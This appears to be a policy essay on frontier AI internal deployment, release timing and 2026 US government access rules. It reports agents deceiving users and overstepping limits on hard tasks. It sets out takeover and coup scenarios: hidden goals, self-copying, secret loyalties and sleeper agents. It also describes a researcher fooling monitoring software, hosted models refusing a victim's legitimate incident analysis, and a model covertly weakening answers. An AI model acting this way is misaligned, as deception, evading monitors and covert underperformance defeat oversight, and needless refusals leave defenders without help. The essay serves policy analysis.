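METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the behavior behind this conclusion. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to look as if they had. METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain lasting power outside an artificial test. It therefore observed the cheating but inferred the small rogue deployment from what agents could do and how they behaved. METR also forecast that rogue deployments would become substantially harder to stop within months.

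A model that helps build its successor can pass on its faults. Delaney and colleagues describe how a model or a person could corrupt the training data, tests or AI graders that shape the next generation, with effects that compound over time. By the spring of 2026, agents were doing significant engineering work at the four companies METR studied, so models have the opportunity to do this. The claim that a fault could survive several generations unnoticed still rests on inference.

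Using an AI to build its successor can also widen the gap between what a company has and what the public knows about. Suppose that better methods let developers get three times as much out of the same computing power each year. If a company's internal AI lets its researchers do two years' work in one, they get nine times as much, because they triple it twice. An outsider who judges progress by released models would expect a factor of three. The company may not want to correct that impression. Delaney and Acharya ask why it would sell a tool that would speed up its rivals' research too.

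### Apollo's two scenarios

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) combines these mechanisms into two scenarios. The researchers wrote the report for Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and they use the scenarios to illustrate what worries them most.

In one scenario, the company loses control of its AI. The company puts a model to work on AI research without realizing that the model has hidden goals. The work goes well, so the company gives the model more computing power and more of the research. Staff check less of the model's work because it produces too much, too quickly, for them to read. The model uses its position to run research that nobody asked for, such as how to copy itself out of the company or give other AI systems its goals. It also helps to train its successors, which may inherit those goals. Eventually it is involved in so many important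 processes that it controls the company in practice, though the staff still believe they do. None of this has to be visible outside the company, because the company doesn't have to release a product for it to happen.

In the other scenario, the model may do exactly what its owners want. A company uses AI to speed up its own research, and each improvement speeds up the next. It then replaces much of its workforce with AI agents that work faster and around the clock, and pulls far ahead of its competitors. Its economic lead turns into political power as it acquires abilities that normally belong to states, such as advanced cyberweapons and large-scale intelligence analysis. Voters and courts have no say in how the company uses them. Its leaders may gradually become too powerful to regulate, or a small group may use the AI to overthrow a government. Officials who don't know what the company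 has built cannot prepare for either outcome.

Both scenarios begin with things that already happen. Companies give unreleased models research work, and agents sometimes deceive their users. The later steps are forecasts. In early 2026, METR found agents much weaker at stealth, strategic judgment and anticipating an opponent than at software engineering. A model would need all three to take over a company unnoticed. The finding is less reassuring about the power scenario, because a group of people misusing an obedient model can supply the strategy themselves.

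### AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), written for the research group Forethought, develops the political argument further. It starts from the fact that a would-be dictator needs soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom can refuse, leak the plan or change sides. If AI can do their jobs, this check on power disappears.

The paper identifies three ways in which AI could make a coup easier. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that obey them personally. Somebody could train a secret loyalty into a model, so that it appears to serve everyone but helps one person when it matters. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI abilities that could decide a struggle for power, such as planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. The head of an AI project might set huge numbers of copies to work on these tasks while the government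 still had older models.

Secret loyalties depend less directly than sole access on who gets a model first. They have to be inserted during development, when few people can inspect the model. If the loyalty survives testing, governments and armies may install the model themselves because it is the best available. Experiments suggest that this could work technically. Delaney and Acharya cite a 2024 study in which researchers built "sleeper agents", models that passed safety tests but misbehaved when they met a particular trigger. However, the researchers planted the behavior themselves. The claims that a company's leaders would do so and that the loyalty would hold through a real coup are forecasts about people as much as about technology.

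A coup may also not be the main danger. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a paper on how civilians might lose control of AI-dependent institutions, notes that modern democracies decline more often because elected leaders weaken the checks on them than because soldiers seize power. It considers gradual consolidation probably more plausible than a coup involving AI. If so, early access matters somewhat less, because a government that uses AI to monitor its opponents over many years may manage with models that anyone can buy.

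### Objections

Critics of outside scrutiny can point out that a company has to use a model before it can test it well. Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview is good evidence for this. Staff could start using new versions of earlier models as soon as tests during training suggested they were ready, but Anthropic added a 24-hour check before letting Mythos Preview act as an agent on internal systems. A team ran about a dozen kinds of test, including a replay of a week's real coding requests, and found no sign of consistent harmful goals. Anthropic found the most concerning behaviors only later, while monitoring internal use. Many of the worst were too rare to show up in a day, and a small group of testers couldn't reproduce the variety of work that a whole company gives a model.

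OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) similarly reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks exposed new kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests. According to Tarre's *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (2026), the persistence that let the model work for so long also gave it more chances to do things its users didn't want.

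These cases show that banning internal use until outsiders have approved a model would leave everyone knowing less about it. But METR asks only that companies test for dangerous abilities before *widespread* internal use and monitor what happens afterward. A company learns from internal use only if somebody monitors it, and Adler, after reviewing the companies' public documents, worried that much of it went unmonitored. At a minimum, Adler wants developers to log all internal use, search the logs for signs of deception and follow up. Outsiders could read the results without delaying anyone's work.

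Another objection is that companies have their own reasons to be careful. A model that sabotages research harms its developer first, and no developer wants to lose its model's weights to a rival. Companies' recent conduct offers some support for this. Anthropic published errors it had found in its own training, monitoring and security. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions, so Anthropic had greatly improved the model before partners got it. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reported that in August, after an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI set new requirements for safe development and had its largest reinforcement-learning run on hold.

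Delaney and Acharya reply that the market still gives companies too little reason to be cautious. Protection against the most capable states would be prohibitively expensive for a single company, and it would slow research and put off recruits who are used to an open workplace. Some security work, such as fixing shared open-source code, helps competitors as much as the company that pays for it. A company that waits for a breach before it invests may act too late, because good security takes time to build. A developer's self-interest also offers no protection if its own leaders misuse the model. Other employees may object, and some do speak up. Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Such disclosures make complete secrecy less likely, but news readers can't check whether the fears are justified.

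Disclosure also carries risks. A company that describes its unreleased model shows rivals what is possible and helps thieves choose what to steal. METR concedes that openness can conflict with security and that keeping a model's existence secret offers some protection. It therefore asks companies to publish their rules for handling such models and to disclose dangerous abilities responsibly, though not necessarily immediately. Delaney and colleagues would have companies share details of their defenses against insiders only with regulators, in a confidential annex, because a public version could guide malicious employees.

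Confidential disclosure largely addresses the worry about thieves, but it requires the public to trust whoever reads the annex. METR acknowledges limits to that trust. Its agreements for the *Frontier Risk Report* let any company drop out without public notice and remove private information about itself. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither well supported nor important to its conclusions, partly because it depends on good relations with the companies.

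One can accept this argument without wanting models released sooner. Delaney and Acharya see advantages in keeping a model internal for a while, since cyber defenders can use the time to prepare. But Patel (2026) argues for earlier release in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, and would forbid a developer to use a model to build a successor until the public has had that model for at least 90 days.

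### Would outside scrutiny change the outcome?

The argument holds only if internal models are dangerous, outsiders see little of them, and more scrutiny would lead to different results. For scrutiny to make that difference, an outsider would have to notice, in time, something that the staff had missed or were willing to tolerate. Somebody would then need the power or influence to act on it.

Mythos Preview is a poor example for the critics, because Anthropic found the worst behaviors itself and reduced them before release, so an outside observer might have changed nothing. The missing biology filter is a better example. Anthropic didn't restore it for eleven months, and someone whose job was to compare the company's stated safeguards with its actual settings might have noticed sooner. The METR researcher who fooled Anthropic's monitoring software gave the company an outsider's view of its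 weaknesses, but a member of Anthropic's staff had proposed the exercise, so it shows that outsiders can be useful to a company that wants their help.

Showing that outsiders would help in the power scenarios requires a different kind of proof, because the danger there is that the people in charge would be acting deliberately. Outsiders would have to be harder to silence than employees, and the company would have to be unable to dismiss them, but they wouldn't need to be better than the staff at finding faults.

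## The case for early and broad release

Supporters of early and broad release regard release itself as a form of oversight. Many people independent of the developer test the model and publish what they find. Voters and legislators can see firsthand what AI can do, and the developer's staff and chosen partners lose the advantage of having the model to themselves.

Two arguments for early and broad release appeared around the end of June 2026. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, worries that an AI, or a few people using one, could take over. OpenAI objects that restricted access keeps good tools from the people who need them.

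### The argument from takeover risk

The AI Futures Project's essay *Beware delaying public deployment* describes a cycle in which a company uses an AI for research that helps build a more capable successor, then releases the successor. If the successor wants to take over and is able to, it does. Otherwise the company puts it to work on the next model.

Although the catastrophe in this cycle happens after a release, the essay argues that a safety check just before release comes too late, because the AI that does the research determines its successor's goals. In the group's scenario *AI 2027*, a system named Agent-4 fully automates AI research in late 2027 and builds a successor, Agent-5, with goals its makers never intended. By December, company and government leaders defer to Agent-5. Its descendant kills off humanity in 2030, long after anyone could have stopped it.

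According to the essay, people probably wouldn't manage to hold back such a system at the last moment. The system might pass the tests by appearing safe, or outmaneuver the people who want to delay it. Competitive pressure might push the company to release it anyway. It might also escape, or somebody might steal it and release it.

The argument is that delaying release also does harm, because the company keeps improving its internal models while the public uses old ones. People then have less time to understand the technology and respond to it, and outside safety researchers have weaker models to study and work with. According to the essay, giving the model only to selected partners, as in Project Glasswing, would miss most of the benefits of broad release.

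The tentative recommendation is that developers shouldn't delay release unless they also slow development and internal use. A stronger claim, in a footnote, is that the best policy for models that can nearly automate AI research would be to release them before using them for that research. Patel's 90-day rule has a similar aim.

One reader commented that the argument really supports delaying development and internal use, which seems right. If the danger lies in the goals of the AI doing the research, releasing that AI doesn't remove the danger by itself. Release helps only if someone outside the company notices a problem and can make the company act on it.

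The essay also criticizes laws that apply at release because they could widen the gap between internal and public models. One example is California's SB 53, which requires companies to publish a risk assessment before deploying a frontier model. But SB 53 also requires California's confidential summaries of internal use, so it provides some oversight before release.

### The argument from fairness and defense

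OpenAI argued for broad release in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), published on June 26, when it limited its new models to a small group of partners at the US government's request. It said this kind of process kept the best tools from users, developers, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad, and should not become "the long-term default". Quartz (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also told employees that the company did not consider a government-curated access list sustainable.

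The point about defenders is the stronger part of the argument. Almost any organization with a computer network may have to defend it, and no partner list can include them all. OpenAI judged that Sol, the largest of the new models, was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at reliably carrying out complete attacks. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete, working attack on its own. If OpenAI is right, broad access to Sol helps defenders more than attackers.

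The same reasoning does not apply to every later model. By September, OpenAI had found that Astra could build complete attacks on a hardened browser, and it limited Astra's advanced cyber abilities to chosen testers. Its June statement had objected to a government-run process, but a security team that can't get a tool is equally badly off whether a company or a government made the decision. OpenAI also earns money from broad release, which is a reason to examine its argument carefully, but not to reject it.

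OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly on July 9, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), so the June restriction made most customers wait only 13 days. OpenAI objected mainly to the prospect of more such waits.

### When filters refused the defenders

That same month, Hugging Face investigated a break-in that later turned out to be the work of OpenAI's models during a test. Its staff wanted AI to help them go through a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the staff first tried frontier models from commercial providers. The analysis required submitting many real attack commands and pieces of malicious code, and the providers' filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish investigators from attackers.

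Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu, on its own computers. The model helped staff reconstruct the attack timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. They finished in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the attack data and credentials inside the company.

Other accounts support this one. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) describes a later Hugging Face report that identified the commercial models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and said they "refused a large part of that work". OpenAI confirmed that Hugging Face was already reconstructing the attack with open-source models when the two companies made contact.

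In *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison (2026) called the attack the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. OpenAI had reduced its models' refusals for the test that led to the attack, while Hugging Face's investigators had to work with the ordinary filters. Willison thinks restrictions meant to make people safer may be making them less safe.

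The episode is weaker evidence against delayed release. Fable was already on general sale when it refused, so an earlier release date would not have helped. Hugging Face lacked permission to use the model's full abilities, which a vetted program could have granted if the company had joined in advance. OpenAI invited the company into a private program afterward, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026).

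Hugging Face doesn't say how much the refusals delayed its investigation, which succeeded without the commercial models. It had the computers and specialists to run a large model itself, which many victims of an attack would lack. It advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, and wrote that the experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

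### What outsiders learn from using a model

*FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, separates tests by the developer and its contractors from tests by independent outsiders. There are far more potential testers outside a company than inside it. As a group, these outsiders have a wider range of expertise, have no conflict of interest, and can respond quickly when a problem appears.

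Broad release lets researchers repeat other people's tests and check the results. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) points out that repeating a test requires the same version of the model to stay available after newer ones replace it. Repeated testing also makes it harder for a developer to report only its best runs. Researchers who have signed no agreement with the developer don't need its approval to publish.

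Even researchers who pay for an account are not always free to study the model. Developers' terms of service often prohibit safety research, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), so a researcher who exposes a flaw risks a ban or a lawsuit. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a "safe harbor", a promise by companies not to punish research in the public interest.

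Hosted models are also awkward to test. Providers sometimes update a model halfway through an evaluation, or substitute a weaker version when their computers are busy, without telling anyone. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists these problems, along with severe limits on how many requests evaluators can send. Published weights avoid these problems because a downloaded copy stays the same.

Anthropic's release of Fable 5 on June 9 is a good test of the claim that public use exposes faults. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the model's filters before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities. Yet three days after launch, the government knew of a narrower method found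 by researchers at Amazon. It got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code exploiting one.

Anthropic considered the finding minor, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could do the same things. The company still trained a new filter that blocks the method more than 99% of the time, and opened a program for outside researchers to report jailbreaks. So wider access probably revealed something the earlier testers had missed. But Amazon was already one of Anthropic's Glasswing partners, and its researchers were not typical users.

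Critics found another fault within hours of the launch by reading the 319-page system card, not by using the model. A paragraph in the card disclosed that Anthropic had designed Fable 5 to give weaker answers to requests about building frontier AI models, without telling the user (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Anthropic apologized and made the limits visible by the next day.

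Users would have struggled to discover Fable 5's silent safeguards themselves, because a slightly worse answer looks like an ordinary mistake. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) explains that people can report a visible filter when it blocks harmless work, and that such complaints have made Anthropic's filters more accurate. Anthropic could have published the system card without releasing the model, as it did with Mythos Preview in April. The release mattered because it gave thousands of people who wanted to use Fable 5 for research a reason to care about the card's paragraph on these safeguards.

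However freely people can use the public model, they can't see its training data, the company's logs or the unfiltered versions that staff use, and they can't test the abilities that the filters withhold. No customer could have discovered that Anthropic's contractors were working without the biology filter, because the customers' own filter was on. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that risks like these depend on a developer's live systems and working practices, so evaluators have to study them from inside the company.

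Outsiders may also lack the resources to evaluate models they have permission to test. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that rising computing costs and the pace of new models are straining independent evaluators.

### What a release makes irreversible

The main objection to releasing early is that a company can't fully take back a release, whereas it can end a delay at any time. The strength of this objection depends on the kind of release. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June, and METR notes that this stops further misuse by customers. But the developer can't recall an attack program that somebody has already written with the model's help, or answers that a rival has saved to train its own model. If the developer has published the weights, it can't withdraw the model at all. Hugging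 Face's investigators could use GLM-5.2 because its weights were published, and attackers can use it for the same reason.

*Beware delaying public deployment* accepts part of the objection. It argues that delay probably reduces misuse in the near term, has unclear effects over roughly one to five years, and is likely to be harmful in the long run because society would be less prepared. It considers the risk of catastrophe from models like Mythos quite low, and biology a harder case than cybersecurity because defense is probably more difficult, though filters on biology do less harm to defenders. These are one forecaster's judgments, and the essay supports them with no measurements.

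The usual reply is to release the model with safeguards. OpenAI did this on September 3 with Astra, even though it was the company's first model rated "Critical" for cyber abilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes training the model to refuse harmful requests, setting stricter limits for suspicious users, and monitoring the model's own actions. In a company test, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving prohibited cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 8.5% would still have to get past separate filters.

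No developer expects these defenses to be perfect. Anthropic thinks somebody will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. Stricter filters lower that risk, but the one Anthropic added after the Amazon report also interrupts harmless programming more often. A company can start with crude filters and refine them later. Anthropic did this with biology, and estimated that waiting for better filters would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. In the meantime, the public model was of limited use to biologists in their own subject.

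Safeguards also conflict with the takeover argument. The essay suggests that the biggest drawback of release may be that rivals use the model to speed up their own AI research, and it proposes filters against this. But exclusive access gives a developer its greatest advantage in AI research, so the filters would help preserve that advantage. In a complaint about Fable 5 that Goldman quotes, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard said Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else who tried. In *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, proposed giving academics and nonprofit researchers access without the safeguards. That would spread the advantage more widely, but through another vetted program rather than a public release.

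A company can also tell the public about a model early and release it later. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber abilities in Astra and would slow the model's development, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The announcement gave legislators and defenders nearly four weeks' notice before the launch, without giving attackers anything they could use directly.

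This kind of notice tells people what a model can do but doesn't let them use it. A hospital may learn that a model can break into its network, but it still can't use that model to find the weak points before an attacker does. Outsiders also can't repeat the company's tests, so they have to rely on its account of the results, which many don't trust. Willison counted 81 uses of the word "marketing" in one online discussion of the Hugging Face break-in, even though the victim had confirmed the attack.

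## Government access before release: the case and the 2026 record

In 2026 the US government sought early access to AI models, both to test them for dangers and to use them for tasks such as intelligence analysis. It also began to influence which companies received new models. In the spring, Anthropic and OpenAI had made that decision themselves.

### Why governments might come first

State agencies know things about attackers that developers can't find out. An intelligence service may know which control systems a foreign state is trying to enter but be unable to say so without exposing its source. If its staff have the model, they can check whether it would help with those attacks. In May, Reuters' *What we know about US stress tests of Google, xAI and Microsoft* reported that US government scientists concentrate on "demonstrable risks", among them cyberattacks on American infrastructure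 and the development of chemical or biological weapons. A private tester without a security clearance can't check a model's answers against classified information about such weapons.

Governments can also act on what they learn, because they run many of the systems attackers would most like to enter and can order their agencies to repair them. In Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, President Trump told agencies to start these repairs within 30 days. He also told them to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including restricted models where appropriate. Developers' partner programs are least likely to reach small operators like these.

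Another argument for government access is that officials should decide because they are more accountable to the public. They answer to an elected president, and Congress and the courts can check them, while company executives answer mainly to investors. Even Anthropic, in its statement after the government forced two of its models off the market, said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a law that sets out a transparent and fair process. This argument holds only if voters and legislators can find out what the officials decided.

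A government can have early access to AI models without the power to block their release. While the White House was debating its policy, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that some officials wanted the government to see new models first but not to block them. The order Trump signed a month later is close to that position, but the government went further after he signed it.

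### The testing agreements

Government testing in the United States began as a safety policy under President Biden. A 2023 executive order led to the creation of an AI Safety Institute, and in 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the government their major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that those agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier company. The American institute also promised to test models jointly with its British counterpart and share access to them, according to the UK AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*.

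Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, and the institute became CAISI. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, people expected CAISI to turn from safety to speeding up AI. But it kept testing and published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In July 2025 the administration pledged to work with technology companies to check their models for national security risks.

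On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that fulfilled the pledge. It had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements, so five developers were now participating. Under the new terms, CAISI can evaluate a model before release, study it again afterward and do related research. Developers may hand over versions with weaker safeguards or none, and some testing can take place in classified settings. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reported that CAISI had already run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Microsoft said it would build shared datasets and test procedures with the government's scientists, according to Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026). Microsoft also signed a similar agreement with AISI.

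A group called TRAINS, which CAISI oversees, runs the tests. It draws on the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and on the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. This allows people with classified knowledge to test the model. But *US to evaluate upcoming models* reports that the administration did not disclose the details of the agreements or what controls it might impose on a model that did badly.

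CAISI's director, Chris Fall, had just started at the time. The administration had reportedly pushed out his predecessor, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee who had held the job for four days. Meanwhile, the White House was considering whether to require approval before any deployment. Officials fought over how strict and how mandatory the new system should be, which delayed the executive order for weeks.

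### What Section 3 of the order provides

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the Defense Department (which it calls the Department of War) and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to produce a test and a framework. It leaves most of the details to them.

The test measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The process is classified, including the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, but doesn't need their agreement. The wording is somewhat unclear on whether "determination" means setting the threshold or judging a particular model. The natural reading is both, which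 would let one official set the threshold and decide which models exceed it. Officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and the order contains no procedure for contesting them.

Only cyber abilities count toward the order's threshold. A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen would not be a covered frontier model, although CAISI might still test it under the May agreements.

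The framework is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release "to other trusted partners". The developer can also work with the government to select those partners, who get early access to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

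Under the order, the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be long before the public does. News reports, such as AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), often describe the 30 days as a period before public release. The order's use of the word "other" implies that the government regards itself as one of the trusted partners and simply gets the model first. If a developer gave officials the full 30 days and then let partners work with the model for another 60, the public would wait 90 days. Nothing in the order limits the second period. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer could give officials only two days.

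Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for new models. That clause doesn't limit the government's powers under other laws, including export controls, and the government used one of those powers ten days later.

### Access for use

On June 5 Trump signed a second document, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on the government's own use of AI. It directs the military, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies to give their staff wide access to the strongest models "without delay". It also gives them 120 days to revise their purchasing rules so they can quickly adopt new models from several suppliers.

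The memorandum's stated purpose is "closing the capability gap" between the public and the national security workforce, which assumes that government staff were behind ordinary customers because purchasing and security approval take so long. An agency can overcome that delay without getting a model before anyone else. But the two documents work together, because an agency that receives a covered model for testing a month before the partners do could also start preparing to use it.

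The difference between testing a model and using it matters for oversight. A test needs a few specialists and ends with a finding, which may lead the developer to fix something. Use can involve thousands of people and go on for years, and an agency that uses a model wants it to stay as capable as possible. An intelligence officer may see a useful tool in the same ability to break into networks that a tester would report as a danger. The Congressional Research Service expects agencies to use the review period to probe models for both offensive and defensive cyber applications.

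The order makes access under the framework subject to "use" requirements, among others. The government hasn't published those requirements, so outsiders can't tell whether they would bar the NSA from using a model in its own operations during the 30 days.

NSPM-11 also reduces the developer's control after delivery. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system the military depends on unless the government knows and approves. This restriction is understandable, because a commander can't rely on a system that its maker might switch off during a battle. Agencies are also to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes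 the United States as one of the largest customers for a technology it did not design and cannot replicate. But the power to withdraw a model is one of the main safeguards in the companies' own access programs, and the memorandum removes it for the users with the most dangerous work.

Checks on government use therefore have to come from inside the government. The memorandum requires agencies to respect the Constitution and privacy law, bans unlawful surveillance, and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance. It also provides for a classified annex on sensitive issues. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC says the memorandum "pays lip service" to civil liberties.

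### The June interventions

On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals. Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the security concern. Officials described the Amazon researchers' method of bypassing Fable's filters, but only orally. The US government had helped test those filters before the launch.

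The directive applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It therefore restricted internal deployment, a stage that most American rules had left to the companies. Under export law, letting a foreign national use controlled technology can count as an export even if both stay in the country. Anthropic disabled the models for all customers instead of trying to sort them by nationality. One reason sorting was difficult, the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, is that many companies had built the models into their own software, so a foreign employee might be using one without ever logging in to Claude. The firm knew of no earlier case in which the United States had used export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

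Security experts criticized the decision. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the research behind it and told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw any factual basis for the action. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, said there was "some truth" to the alarm about Mythos's cyber abilities, but blamed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for worrying everyone.

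On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5, the version with tighter safeguards, stayed off until June 30, when the government lifted the directive. Restoring Mythos first makes sense if officials cared most about who was using the model, since they could check a short list of organizations but not the general public. It is harder to explain as a response to the original complaint, which was about Fable's filters.

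In OpenAI's case, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of partners before any wider release. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company in advance to restrict a launch. Axios' source said officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities. OpenAI had already been working with the administration on the release and had let officials preview the model. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick discussed the model with Sam Altman on June 24 and wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

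OpenAI began its preview two days later with about 20 customers. It did not name them publicly, but the government knew who they were, and AsiaOne describes them as approved by the administration. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that the administration was deciding "company by company" who got the newest model, with no law, process or oversight.

Neither intervention used the executive order's framework, which didn't exist yet. The government relied on export law for its directive against Anthropic, while its request to OpenAI had no evident legal force. But the request came within two weeks of the directive, so OpenAI would have found it hard to treat as purely optional.

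### Partner lists and the unpublished framework

In July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that Anthropic's list of Glasswing partners and OpenAI's list for Daybreak would now need explicit government approval. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies took part voluntarily. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* presents both accounts and favors the one from CNBC's sources. Read literally, the accounts are compatible, because a government can approve the names on a partner list without formally approving a model's release, and the official denied only the latter.

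The same week, the White House launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse that the executive order had called for to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. A single anonymous source told CNBC that Gold Eagle would also put the White House in charge of deciding which companies could use new models, which would be a much larger task than the one in the order. Later practice lends this account some support. Since October, Anthropic has reviewed applications for the top tier of its cyber program together with the US government.

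The framework was ready by the August 1 deadline. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. On August 4 officials went through it with staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and several other companies. Most of what the public knows about its contents comes from people who attended that meeting or heard about it. The table compares the published order with their accounts, mainly as Nolan (2026) reported them in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

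| | Executive Order 14409 | The framework, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those whose cyber abilities pass a classified threshold | Closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities that pose a national security risk; neither term clearly defined |
| Open-weight models | Not mentioned | Left out |
| Government's period | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | Up to 30 days before release |
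| Version of the model | Developers can ask about models still under development | As close to launch-ready as possible |
| Who decides or reviews | The NSA director determines which models are covered | Officials from several agencies run the review |
| Protection of the model | Rules on confidentiality, insider risk, use and nondisclosure | High-security environments, detailed access logs, limits on employees' access |
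| Trusted partners | Government and developer select them together | Criteria and names undisclosed |

Because the request covers nearly finished models, the government may not see them very early. Anthropic's staff had used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the first partners got it. An agency that received a similar model 30 days before the partners would have missed about the first two weeks of internal use, when the model would already have been writing code and doing research. Waiting has a practical advantage, because tests on an unfinished version may be a poor guide to the one people will use. But officials who see only the final version can do little about risks that arise while the model is still in the lab.

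The limits on employees' access could change this. Nolan takes them to mean that a company's own staff could make only limited use of its model during the government's review, which would be an unusual restriction on internal deployment. But it's unclear from the phrase Nolan quotes from Axios whose employees are meant. The executive order calls for protection against "insider risk" when the government holds a developer's model, so the limits may apply to government staff.

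*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people who said the policy would not apply to open-weight models. This would exclude the Chinese releases that worry Washington most. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released on the day of CNBC's report in July, matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. But the government could hardly expect a Chinese company to submit its model voluntarily, and early access is impossible once the weights are public. The exemption matters more to American developers of open models. They would avoid the review, but some fear customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

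By September, organizations hoping to become trusted partners still didn't know their status. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". More than 25 groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. On September 10, CBS News reported that the White House had not yet published it.

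### Britain's place in the order

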